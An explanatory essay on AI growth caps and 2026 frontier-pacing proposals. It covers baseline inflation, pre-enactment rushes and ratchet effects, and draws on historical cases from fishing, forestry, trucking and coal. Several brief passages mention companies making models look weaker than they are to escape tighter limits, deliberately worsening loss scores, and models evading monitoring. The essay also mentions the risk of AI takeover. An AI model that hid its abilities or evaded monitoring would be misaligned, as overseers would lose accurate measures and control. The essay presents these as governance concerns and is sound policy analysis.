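# Baseline inflation, pre-enactment rushes and ratchet effects in AI growth caps

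## What is an AI growth cap, and why does its starting point matter?

An AI growth cap is a rule that limits how much some quantity in AI development may increase per period. The quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the period is usually a year. A growth cap depends on a past level, unlike an absolute ceiling, which is a fixed limit such as a road's speed limit. For example, a rule that rents may rise by at most 3% a year can't be applied without knowing last year's rent.

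An AI growth cap needs a baseline, the past or current level from which the rule measures permitted growth. The baseline determines each allowance, the amount that a developer, firm or country may use in a given period. AI developers who expect a cap would have a reason to raise their baselines before it begins, just as a landlord who hears in spring that rent control begins in autumn has a reason to raise the rent in summer.

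### Counting training compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that AI chips perform. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^25. An increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude is roughly a doubling, and an increase of 0.2 is growth of about 58%. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at five times a year. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

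Compute is a proxy for capability, which is what most advocates of a limit care about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capability directly, but they point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computing operations are easier to define and measure.

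Proposals still differ in what they count. Scher and colleagues include large searches over training settings in their definition of a training run, so long as the searches change a model's parameters. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, leaves out trial models that people looked at and discarded, but adds the compute of a larger "teacher" model to the total of any smaller model trained on its output. If a developer trains and discards nine trial models at 10^25 FLOP each, then trains a final model at 10^26, its total is 10^26 if the trials do not count and 1.9 × 10^26 if they do. That difference carries over into every later allowance under a growth cap, whereas under an absolute ceiling it matters only to a developer near the limit.

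### The proposal of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

OpenAI raised the idea of a growth cap twice in 2023 but named neither a rate nor a baseline. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI's leaders published that May, suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capability at the frontier.

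An early proposal specified both a growth rate and a starting year. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post of 30 March, Nardo (2023) proposed that all nations, organisations and individuals together keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo took the figure from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and noted that it matched the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom. Nardo modelled the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, a goal that people could share while disagreeing about how to reach it.

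Under the rule, no model in year Y may have a training footprint above 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP. The exponent starts at 24 because Nardo read the 2022 footprint from Epoch AI's data as about 10^24 FLOP. The limit rises a hundredfold every decade, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the post, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under Nardo's limit, a model of that size would have had to wait until 29 March 2029.

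"Footprint" covers slightly more than raw compute. A fine-tuned model inherits the footprint of the model it was built from. And if a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the footprint of any model that uses it goes up by the same factor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If the footprint counted all of that progress, developers would have to cut their raw compute by nearly half every year to stay on the path.

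The proposal is now out of date. Its limit for 2026 is 6.31 × 10^24 FLOP, but the largest training run known to Epoch AI by the middle of that year, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 80 times the limit, and the formula would not have allowed a run that large until the middle of 2035. The debate has since moved to "pacing the frontier", the subject of *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

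Nardo's handling of the baseline has held up better than the post's numbers. Nardo saw that counting from the day of the negotiation, the natural choice, would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to drag out the talks. The post therefore fixed the baseline at 1 January 2022, fifteen months before it was published. This serves as a control date, a published date after which new activity may not count towards a later allocation. Models trained after 1 January 2022 therefore could not raise the cap's path.

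A reader commenting on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected that the limit had to start at the industry's existing level. Otherwise, everyone who had not built a GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. Nardo answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it grandfathered the existing nuclear powers. (Grandfathering means giving rights or exemptions based on past use or existing status.) The reader replied that those powers could enforce their privilege through embargo or invasion, but GPT-4 did not enable OpenAI to do the same.

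When GPT-4 appeared, Nardo's path stood at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Starting from GPT-4 instead would have made every later limit sixteen times higher, so the cap would have reached any given level six years earlier. Nardo was right about the incentive to delay, but the reader had found the drawback of an early baseline. The further the industry has moved past the chosen date, the more existing models break the rule on its first day.

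### What a higher baseline is worth

Nardo's limits form a fixed path, a schedule of allowances set once from the first baseline and unaffected by later use. Any fixed path with a constant growth rate has the form

allowance in year t = B(1 + g)^t

where B is the baseline, g is the permitted yearly growth as a fraction, and t is the number of years since the baseline date. For Nardo's path B is 10^24 FLOP and g is about 0.58.

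Now multiply the baseline by some factor k. The allowance in year t becomes kB(1 + g)^t, so every later allowance is also k times larger. The advantage does not fade with time. To express it in years, find the number of years s in which permitted growth alone would have produced the same increase:

(1 + g)^s = k, and so s = ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

Under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a doubled baseline gives 0.693 / 0.461, or about 1.5 years, and a tenfold baseline gives 5 years. A quicker way to get the same result is to divide the orders of magnitude added to the baseline by the orders of magnitude permitted each year.

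| Baseline raised by | Cap of 0.1 a year | Cap of 0.2 a year | Cap of 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| a factor of 2 | 3 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| a factor of 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Each row shows that a high baseline gives a longer head start under a stricter cap, because each year of permitted growth is smaller and closing the same gap takes more years. As g approaches zero, the head start grows without limit. A freeze in which each developer may only repeat its own largest past run would make today's lead permanent.

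Suppose that training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, as Epoch AI finds, while governments negotiate a cap of 0.2 a year, measured from the day they sign. If they take an extra year to sign, the baseline rises by 0.7. Had they signed at the start of that year, the cap would have allowed growth of only 0.2. The difference of 0.5 equals two and a half years of growth under the cap.

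These are years of permitted growth, so a developer gains nothing from a bigger allowance if it lacks the money or chips to use the one it has. The leading developers would probably have enough of both, because the frontier is growing more than three times as fast as a 0.2 cap would permit.

A cap on capability would have the same weakness, though the calculation would differ. Frontier models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, have recently risen by 14 points a year. If a cap halved that to 7 points, a baseline set 7 points too high would allow an extra year's growth at the capped rate.

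### One developer, three responses

Larkfield is an invented developer whose largest training run this year used 10^26 FLOP. In June the legislature passes a growth cap that takes effect on 1 January. The cap lets each developer's largest run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, starting from its largest run of the current year. Larkfield can expect an allowance of 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and 2.51 × 10^26 in the second.

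Larkfield had planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the following summer, when it would break the limit, so it rents extra chips and does the run in November instead. This doubles its baseline and gains it a year and a half of permitted growth. The expansion is real, since Larkfield uses the chips and has a more capable model months earlier than it would have without the law. When many developers do this, it is called a pre-enactment rush, a rise in an activity between the announcement of a limit and its start.

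Alternatively, Larkfield does no extra training and reports a run of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. It might pad the figure by adding discarded trials, or make it up. At first only the record changes, but the inflated figure lets Larkfield use 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year. That is three times what it actually used before, while the regulator's records show growth of 58%.

Baseline inflation means raising the measured or reported baseline to get a larger allowance. The false report is a clear case, and the November run is another if Larkfield did it for that purpose. A regulator needs different remedies for the two. An early control date keeps the November run from raising the baseline, but it does nothing about a false report about the year before.

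The remaining behaviour occurs after the cap has started. Suppose Larkfield reported honestly, is allowed 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, and needs only 1.2 × 10^26. On a fixed path it has no reason to use the rest, since next year's allowance will be 2.51 × 10^26 whatever it does. But some caps have an updating rule, a formula that sets the next allowance based on past use. Under such a rule, leaving compute unused may reduce Larkfield's later allowances, so it may train a larger model than it has any use for. Economists call this a ratchet effect, a change in present behaviour caused by the expectation that present results will set future targets or allowances. The needless training consumes chips and electricity, and it may produce a stronger model than the developer would otherwise have wanted.

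### Why a ceiling can still cause a rush

An absolute ceiling does not depend on a developer's past use, so it has no baseline B. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are the same for a developer that has trained at 10^26 FLOP and one that has never trained anything. Keep the Future Human sets its ceiling at 10^27 FLOP and lets an international agency lower it to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that is safe. Under either rule, Larkfield would gain no extra allowance from its November run or its false report.

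Growth caps are appealing partly because developers may be able to scale up very fast if a ceiling holds for years and then suddenly ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this stored-up potential an overhang and tentatively suggests a ceiling that rises gradually rather than one that expires. It also argues that developers probably would not catch up all the way, because they learn how to do each large training run from the one before.

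A ceiling also has a start date, and developers may gain a lot by finishing models before it. The treaty draft bans new training but leaves existing models in use. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training, which the draft permits up to 10^23 FLOP. A developer that completes a run of 10^27 FLOP a week before the treaty takes effect therefore keeps a model that no rival may lawfully build afterwards. Its limit for the next year is still the same as everyone else's, whereas under a growth cap the same run would have raised its allowance in every later year. The nuclear test treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits also left time before its limit applied. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, but its 150-kiloton limit on underground tests applied only after 31 March 1976.

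How much a developer gains by rushing to train a model before a rule takes effect depends on how the rule treats existing models. Keep the Future Human would prohibit training or deploying any model above 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifts the limit. A developer that rushed to finish a larger training run before the ban would then own a model it could not lawfully deploy.

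## Which AI pacing proposals of 2026 depend on a starting point?

Nardo's formula is a growth cap in the strict sense, with a baseline and a yearly rate. The proposals described here that AI company staff and outside researchers put forward between July and December 2026 instead limit a share of compute, a test score or the date on which a model may start work. None of them sets a percentage by which a developer's compute may grow each year. Some still contain a reference level that a developer could move, but how much the developer would gain by moving it varies a lot between designs.

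The series began in July with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. As Lifland and colleagues quote it, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. "Pacing" here means controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability get built. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The letter set no limit, so developers had no starting point to shift.

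### Limits on shares of compute

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, answered the letter in August with a set of options. In the plan by Lifland and colleagues, each company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The safety minimum would start at perhaps 5% and rise once the arrangement seemed to work.

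In November the same group proposed a single maximum. Larsen and Dean would let a company use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which they define as any work with a positive effect on capabilities, including experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using existing models to help with either. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. The scheme could begin voluntarily and become law later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, had already included figures on compute allocation.

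A share cap has no historical baseline. If c is the permitted share and T is the company's total compute in the period, then

allowance = c × T

and nothing in the formula refers to an earlier year. A company that spent heavily on capabilities research before the cap gets no credit for it. In the example disclosure that Larsen and Dean provide, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, and another 2% serves customers but produces data that the company then trains on. With 100 units of compute, this company would have to cut its capabilities work from 66 units to 15. It could return to 66 only when its total reached 440 units. If the total doubled every year, that would take a little over two years.

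A developer that wants a larger allowance therefore has reason to raise T. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, has 100 units and rents 20 more. Its allowance rises from 15 units to 18, so it pays for 20 units to gain three. This is worthwhile if the new chips serve paying customers, who cover the cost, but not if they sit idle. Larkfield also keeps the extra three units only as long as it keeps the chips, whereas the gain from a higher baseline under a growth cap is permanent.

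Some accounting details could make padding easier. In the example disclosure, idle chips make up 7% of the total. If the cap used the same total, unneeded old hardware would add to the allowance. Larsen and Dean would convert different chips into a common unit, so a slow chip would add little, but the conversion rates would then be open to dispute. A company could also move work out of the capped category without changing T, by calling capabilities research something else or having an outside firm do it, which would make the auditor's job hard.

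The August plan has a version of this last problem. A customer could use a company's models to generate training data and sell the data back, passing off capabilities work as customer service. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers produce. They also suggest that the government adjust the minimum shares as it measures how capable the models are. The rule would then depend on past results again, but here a company would want its models to look weaker than they are, to avoid tighter shares. Lifland and colleagues mention this risk and suggest that auditors fine-tune the models to bring out hidden abilities.

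Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. A company that left the scheme could also speed up suddenly by switching chips back from customer service. And a constant share produces most of its delay early, while models are relatively weak. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered this a serious drawback, since extra time is more useful when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research.

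For that reason they preferred, in principle, a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A risk ceiling has no baseline to inflate, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for lower estimates.

### What pretraining loss measures

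Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training rewards good results. Pretraining loss is a score for the first stage. It shows how well the model predicts text that it has not seen:

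loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

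In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

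### A common limit on loss

Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities to appear as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki suggests a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning as one milestone. The proposal does not set the limit or specify who would judge whether a developer had crossed it.

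A single limit that applies to everyone is an absolute ceiling, but someone has to choose the number, and the latest models are the obvious guide. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a loss below the lowest already reached on the first day, for at least the next few months. If each company instead promised not to go below its own lowest loss, a company at 0.72 would remain behind a rival at 0.70 until the limit was lifted.

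That gap is small in absolute terms. At the pace of 2026, a fall of 0.02 takes less than seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace. A developer with a few weeks' notice could therefore improve its position a good deal by bringing a training run forward.

Before the limit begins, a developer that wants room to grow has an incentive to make its loss look low, because a lower reference level permits stronger models. Once the limit applies, it has an incentive to make each new model's loss look high, so that a strong model appears to comply. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of an excellent model trained never to use the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as an unusual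 training objective or data that worsens the score, may be hard to tell from honest design choices.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter, for a total loss of 1.39. If one model splits the word into two tokens, its average loss is 0.69 per token. If the other splits it into three, its average is 0.46, even though both predicted the word equally well. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The adjustment is indeed easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. But the choice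 of unit would still determine how close each company starts to the limit, so each would have a reason to argue for the unit that favors it.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

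One problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. In Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

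Kaplan also thinks that developers could worsen their loss scores with almost no harm to their models. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), summarising the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

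Supporters of a loss limit had conceded much of this before Kaplan wrote. Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, but still thought the measure highly useful. Mowshowitz argued that how scores change across one company's models matters most at first, so comparing companies could wait. Larsen and colleagues would add further limits because a loss limit misses this later training, and they expect companies to amend the standard as people find ways around it. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and that a company could apply them all at once when it ended, so they would like to limit algorithmic progress as well.

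Kaplan's evidence is strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed "common limits" that would use other measurements too. Kaplan suggests three: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last needs its own baseline, because a speed-up is the ratio of the actual pace to the pace people would have managed unaided, and nobody can observe the unaided pace any more. A company that overestimated the unaided pace would make its speed-up look smaller.

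### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but did not say how to set them. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made "speed limits" one of five principles for legislation. It would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for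 its own models, and that this wait may also grow.

The wait is the same for every developer, whatever the size of its past training runs. But "significantly greater" implies a comparison with another model, and the rule's effect depends on which one. Suppose a new model must wait if it scores at least 5 points higher on a capability index. Larkfield's researchers use a model that scores 150, and over three months the company replaces it with models that score 154, 158 and 162. If the regulator compares each model with the one it replaces, Larkfield gains 12 points without having to wait.

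A stricter regulator could compare each new model with the one in use when the rule began. The model that scores 158 would then have to wait. But this starting point would give developers a reason to rush. If Larkfield put the 158 model into use in the last week before the rule, the reference level would rise by 8 points and the 162 model would not have to wait. Larkfield might also overstate the old model's score, but it would have no reason to overstate a new model's, since a high score triggers the delay.

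One version of the August plan from Lifland and colleagues does not depend on a starting point. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the limit depends on each model's completion date. A company that finished a model a month sooner could use it a month sooner, but would gain no advantage for later models. Regulators would still have to decide when training ends, since developers often go on adjusting a model after its main training run.

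Most of the criticism of Amodei's proposal concerns the length of the wait. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

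These estimates are uncertain, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement in a model, however small. If developers could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps, the delay would be shorter. Lifland still supports the idea, wants a longer period and considers Anthropic's experiment useful practice.

### How much a moved level is worth

The designs differ in how large an advantage is and how long it lasts. The table compares them with a growth cap that has a fixed path.

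| Rule | Quantity limited | Reference level | Who sets the level | Gain from moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap | Training compute | Past compute | Regulator, often from developers' reports | A 10% higher baseline allows 10% more compute in every later year |
| Minimum shares (August) | Compute left after customer service and safety work | Company's current total | Government sets the shares; the company's chips set the total | A 10% larger total allows 10% more, for as long as the company keeps it |
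| 15% cap (November) | Compute for capabilities research | Company's current total | Company reports the total; an auditor checks it | The same as for minimum shares |
| Loss limit | Pretraining loss of new models | A number, probably near the current best | Developers jointly | A limit 0.01 lower allows about three more weeks of progress at the pace of 2026 |
| Waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | Capability of an earlier model | Legislators, with an agency able to lengthen the wait | A model that does not count as an advance starts work 60 to 90 days sooner |

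A share cap is the least exposed to a rush before the start date, because nothing that happened before then counts toward it. The loss limit and the waiting period are more exposed, but under the simplest form of either, a rush yields a one-off gain of weeks or months. By comparison, doubling the baseline under a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year yields a gain equal to a year and a half of permitted growth.

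That ranking could change once regulators revise the limits. Pachocki hopes for a series of limits on loss. If each new limit is a fixed number that developers agree on in advance, the first company to reach a low loss gains only once. If each limit is 0.02 below the best loss anyone has achieved so far, the series becomes a growth cap on capability, and a lower starting loss loosens every later limit.

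## Does announcing a limit speed up what it limits?

A developer can move a reference level only if it learns of the rule before regulators fix that level. People learn of most laws in advance, because legislators debate them in public and then leave time to prepare. Studies of fishing, forestry and trucking suggest that people often use this time to do more of whatever the law will restrict. The size of the response varies widely, and a study of coal found very little.

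### When acting early pays

Someone who expects a limit can compare the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting:

gain from acting early = p × (L + A) − C

p is the probability that the limit takes effect. L is the loss from waiting until the rule forbids the activity, rations it or makes it more expensive. A is the value of any extra allowance gained by acting early. C is the cost of acting early, such as loan interest or a higher price for equipment at short notice.

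L and A reflect different motives. A boat owner might fish hard before a closure to escape the rule, or fish hard to get a larger quota when regulators will divide quotas by past catch.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI developer, can bring next summer's training run forward to November by paying $50 million extra for chips. If it waits and the law survives in court, which it thinks is 80% likely, it will have to shrink the run and lose $40 million in profit. Under an absolute ceiling, A is zero, so the expected gain from rushing is 0.8 × 40 − 50, or −$18 million, and Larkfield waits. Under a growth cap that counts this year's runs, suppose the higher baseline is worth another $100 million. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 140 − 50, or $62 million, so Larkfield rushes.

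### Fishing before a closure

Kiribati, a Pacific island nation, closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite records of fishing boats to study how much they fished there before the closure. An algorithm classed each boat's movements as fishing or not fishing, which gave the daily hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres from 2012 to 2016. The paper compared these with fishing in the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, which lie 500 to 1,000 kilometres away and contain mostly the same species of tuna.

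Until August 2013, fishing followed almost the same course in the Phoenix Islands and the comparison waters. The earliest mention of a full closure that the researchers found through Google dates from 1 September 2013, sixteen months before the ban. Fishing in the Phoenix Islands then rose by 130% relative to the comparison waters. The extra fishing equalled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

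This result is surprising because economic theory predicts that boats in open waters already fish until no profit is left, so news of a closure should not draw in more of them. But Kiribati sold limited access rights to some vessels, and crews that knew the area may have had parts of it largely to themselves, which would have left some profit to be made. McDermott and colleagues found that each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to how much it had fished there before, which fits this explanation.

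Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, replied that the closure had nothing to do with the surge. They blamed a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, which increased fishing in several countries' waters and on the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had adjusted for sea surface temperature in each region and found almost the same result. But they had no direct measure of fish stocks, and temperature alone may not show where the tuna went. It remains unclear how much of the 130% the closure caused.

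Good fishing conditions can look like a rush to beat a closure. President Obama created a marine monument off Massachusetts on 15 September 2016, and most commercial fishing there had to stop two months later. Tuna boats began to fish in the area after the announcement, though none had done so at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that activity just outside the boundary rose in the same way, because conditions were good across the whole area that autumn. The fleets also had little reason to hurry, since they had done less than 1% of their fishing inside the monument.

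### Cutting trees before the birds arrive

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage a protected species' habitat only where the species lives, so an owner whose land merely suits the species may cut the trees. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied how owners in North Carolina responded to the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. The law was already in force, so the owners were anticipating the arrival of a bird.

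Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each woodpecker colony. On 200 acres of mature pine, this could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber. Lueck and Michael counted the colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each of 1,199 forest plots that government crews had surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990. They adjusted for the age, species and value of the trees and the quality of the site.

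Plots near more woodpecker colonies were more likely to be harvested. For a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance of harvest during the period was 44.1%. With 171 colonies nearby, the average in the region where the birds were most common, it was 50.9%. Counting colonies within 10 miles gave a similar result, but the effect of colonies within 5 miles was smaller and not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest this may be because some of the closest plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners could no longer cut.

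They estimate that owners cut about 5,000 to 15,000 acres to avoid the law, enough to house 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. They could not tell whether this loss outweighed the habitat the law saved elsewhere. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear whole stands when they did.

Cutting old trees early to keep the birds away cost these owners little and often made them money, because a stand of southern pine grown only for timber is worth about the most at 30 to 35 years, before it is much use for nesting. The incentive weakened when the government eased its demands. In 1992 a draft manual roughly halved the acreage of old pine required per colony, and from 1995 an owner could agree to protect the birds already present in return for freedom from later restrictions. In a follow-up, Lueck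 and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s.

### Trucks and coal

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule cutting its limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from heavy truck engines by at least 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. The EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first, but analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

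A buyer could avoid the surcharge by ordering sooner. At an interest rate of 5%, buying a $100,000 truck a year early costs about $5,000. Before a $7,000 surcharge, anyone who will need a truck within about 17 months would save money by buying it now. If the EPA's figure is right, that window falls to about eight months.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for this effect in monthly sales of the heaviest class of trucks from 1991 to 2015. They compared actual sales with predictions based on the size of the economy, the oil price, the year and the season. In the seven months before the standards, firms bought 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted, or roughly 30% of the whole period's monthly average of about 14,400. In the seven months afterwards, sales fell short by 4,700 to 5,200 a month. The rise and the fall were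 not statistically different in size, which suggests firms moved their purchases forward without buying more trucks in total.

These numbers are uncertain because the oil price rose by 66% in 2007, and because the estimate of early purchases ranges from 2,200 to 7,400 a month when the period measured is four, five, six or eight months instead of seven. The sources also differ on timing. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins take July 2007 as the start of the standards, while NADA, a trade association for vehicle dealers, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra purchases in 2005 and 2006, followed by a drop of 149,272 over the next two years. Dealers have an interest in showing that new standards disrupt sales. ERM (2022), a consultancy, found no evidence that early buying before this or three other sets of engine rules affected jobs in truck manufacturing.

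Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong rush before the truck standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, which cost less and mostly relied on already available technology. In 2007 buyers also worried that the unfamiliar engines would break down. Lam and Bausell (2007) did find that truck production rose 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins expected no rush before limits on greenhouse gases, because the fuel savings would exceed the increase in price.

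The predicted rush was hardest to find in coal. In November 1990, as VoxEU recounts, the Bush administration signed into law the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants starting in 1995. In theory, mine owners who expected to sell less coal later would sell more in the meantime, and owners of high-sulphur coal would have the most reason to do so. Economists call this the green paradox, because the promise of less pollution later increases pollution now.

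In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) tested the theory using data on the price, quantity and sulphur content of coal delivered to US power plants. They found strong evidence that prices fell and some indication that plants used more coal, but no evidence that plants switched to higher-sulphur coal. They concluded that mine owners may well have responded as the theory predicts, but that market conditions and other regulations prevented the harmful result. Price cuts can increase coal use only up to the amount that power plants need.

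### What made the rushes large or small

People rushed most when they stood to lose a lot by waiting and could act early at little expense. The woodpecker rules put at risk valuable timber that owners could sell at once, and the 2007 engine rules meant a surcharge larger than several months' interest. The Atlantic monument, by contrast, closed fishing grounds that boats hardly used, so crews had little reason to rush.

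They also needed the means to act. Truck makers could raise production quickly, and fishing fleets could bring in boats from elsewhere, but mine owners depended on buyers who had their own limits.

More notice did not always mean a longer rush. The truck industry had about six years' warning, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model predicts that firms will buy mostly in the last period before the rule, since one late purchase is enough to avoid the surcharge. In the Phoenix Islands, the fishing surge began soon after the news because a fleet gains from every extra day at sea. A growth cap could resemble either case, depending on its baseline. If the baseline is a developer's largest single run, the developer needs only one big run before the deadline, however long the notice, whereas every extra month of heavy use counts if the baseline is total compute over a year.

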